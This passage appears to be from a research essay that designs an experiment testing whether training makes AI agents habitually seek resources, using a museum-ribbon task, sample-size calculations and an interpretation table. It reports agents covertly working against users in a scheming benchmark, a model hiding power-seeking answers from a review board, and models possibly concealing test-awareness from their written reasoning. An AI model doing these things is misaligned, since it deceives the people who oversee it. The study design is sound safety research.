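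*SchemeArena* (2026) tests whether agents covertly work against the people they serve. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate of such behaviour to between 74% and 81% in four models. A fixed habit would not depend so heavily on one addition to the prompt. But the models may have either reasoned from the goal or taken it as a hint about the role they were supposed to play, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

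### A direct test

A test of carry-over has to vary how often a resource helps the agent in training, and none of these experiments did. A developer could do this with three groups of models that start from the same weights. Each group trains in 20 environments, such as code repositories, shops and databases. Every environment contains an obstacle and a pass that the agent can obtain in one turn. The pass gets the agent past the obstacle in none of the first group's environments, 6 of the second's and 16 of the third's. Where the pass doesn't work, the agent can get past the obstacle by trying a different command.

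All three groups therefore encounter passes equally often and get similar practice at overcoming obstacles, so familiarity and persistence should not differ much between them. The developer should also adjust the tasks so that the groups have similar success rates. Otherwise one group could have more sets in which every attempt gets the same score, and so learn less.

The test takes place on a museum website that no model has seen before, where the agent has to find the date of a painting. At the entrance, it can use one turn to take a green ribbon that opens three more rooms. A notice lists what is in those rooms, and the painting is not on the list. No rule forbids taking the ribbon. The agent can also use a turn to sign a guest book next to the ribbon, which opens nothing. If training made the models more inclined to do anything on offer, they will sign the guest book more often as well.

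The ribbon has to be the same kind of resource as the pass, despite its new name and appearance. Song and colleagues' empowerment estimate could help check this, because it doesn't depend on names. It stayed accurate in small games when the researchers described the same position in many ways.

In a second version of the task, the painting's date is missing from the whole site. *Instrumental Choices* did not include this combination of an impossible task and a useless resource. The developer should run both versions with and without written reasoning, and on the starting model as well as the trained ones. The starting model is needed as a baseline because training discourages the first group from fetching the pass, which never works for that group and wastes a turn. A gap between the first and third groups could therefore come from more seeking in the third or less in the first.

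If 5% of attempts in one group take the ribbon and 10% in another, the number of attempts needed per group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The formula gives about 435 attempts per group.

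That calculation treats the attempts as independent, but attempts by one trained model share the chance effects of its training. If repeated training runs in the same environments produced models whose true rates varied with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, no number of attempts would give 80% power with four models per group. With ten models per group, about 77 attempts per model would be enough. Money is therefore better spent on more training runs than on thousands of attempts by one model.

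| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| On the solvable task, ribbon-taking rises from the first group to the third, while signing the guest book does not | Supports carry-over of a resource-seeking habit |
| Ribbon-taking rises in this way only on the impossible task | Supports carry-over of a narrower habit that starts after a failure |
| Ribbon-taking and signing the guest book rise together | Supports carry-over of exploration, but not of resource-seeking in particular |
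| The groups are alike, but above the starting model | Counts against carry-over of the resource habit and points to a general effect of training |
| The groups are alike, and the same as the starting model | Counts against carry-over and leaves imitation as a possible cause of any ribbon-taking |
| The groups differ only when the developer makes the ribbon useful | Points to better judgement about when such things help |

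The second group is also relevant to the averaging argument, because its models may learn which environments have a working pass and ignore the ribbon in the museum, even though passes often helped them in training. If the first and third groups each take the ribbon in 5% of 435 independent attempts, this rules out a difference of more than about 3 percentage points between them, but a weaker habit could still exist.

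To separate habit from belief, the developer could also train two copies of a model on contrasting invented documents, one set describing museum ribbons as speeding up searches and the other describing them as decoration. If ribbon-taking comes from reasoning, the first copy should take the ribbon much more often, whereas the copies should behave alike if it is pure habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method for graders' preferences. Højmark and colleagues checked it on three models that they had trained to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership, and on short coding tasks it correctly identified whom each model favoured.

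If no model takes the ribbon at first, the developer may want to redesign the museum until one does. The developer should try out new designs on models picked at random from all three groups, and collect fresh data once the design is final. Järviniemi and colleagues explain the risk of trying out designs only on the third group. If the developer keeps the design with the most ribbon-taking, part of that high rate will be luck, so the other groups would look lower even if training had no effect.

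### What such a test would miss

A museum that hands out ribbons is unusual, so a model may suspect that it is being tested. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned being evaluated, but its tasks were designed to look like ordinary office work. A model's recognition of tests can also change during training. In one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI found that explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment environments. Such a change affects the comparison with the starting model more than the comparison between groups, because all groups go through the same amount of training.

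A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. During the same run, OpenAI's model reasoned increasingly about oversight in a scenario where it could hide power-seeking survey answers from a review board, yet its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down. In another scenario, reasoning about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between that run and the released model. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

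The ribbon is deliberately harmless, so a model's reluctance to break rules can't hide a habit. But how often a model takes a ribbon is a poor guide to how often it would take forbidden administrator rights, because safety training may stop it from taking the rights without affecting whether it takes the ribbon.

Few groups could afford to train thirty large models, so the test would probably use small ones. A small model may not generalise from a ribbon in a museum to a pass in a code repository. A larger model might, and so carry the habit further. It might also detect more reliably that the ribbon is useless, as Thorstad expects, and leave it at the desk. Repeating the test with models of several sizes would show which effect is stronger over that range. Twenty tidy environments would still leave out much of frontier training, which involves thousands of environments, months of successive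 stages and tasks that nobody realised were broken.
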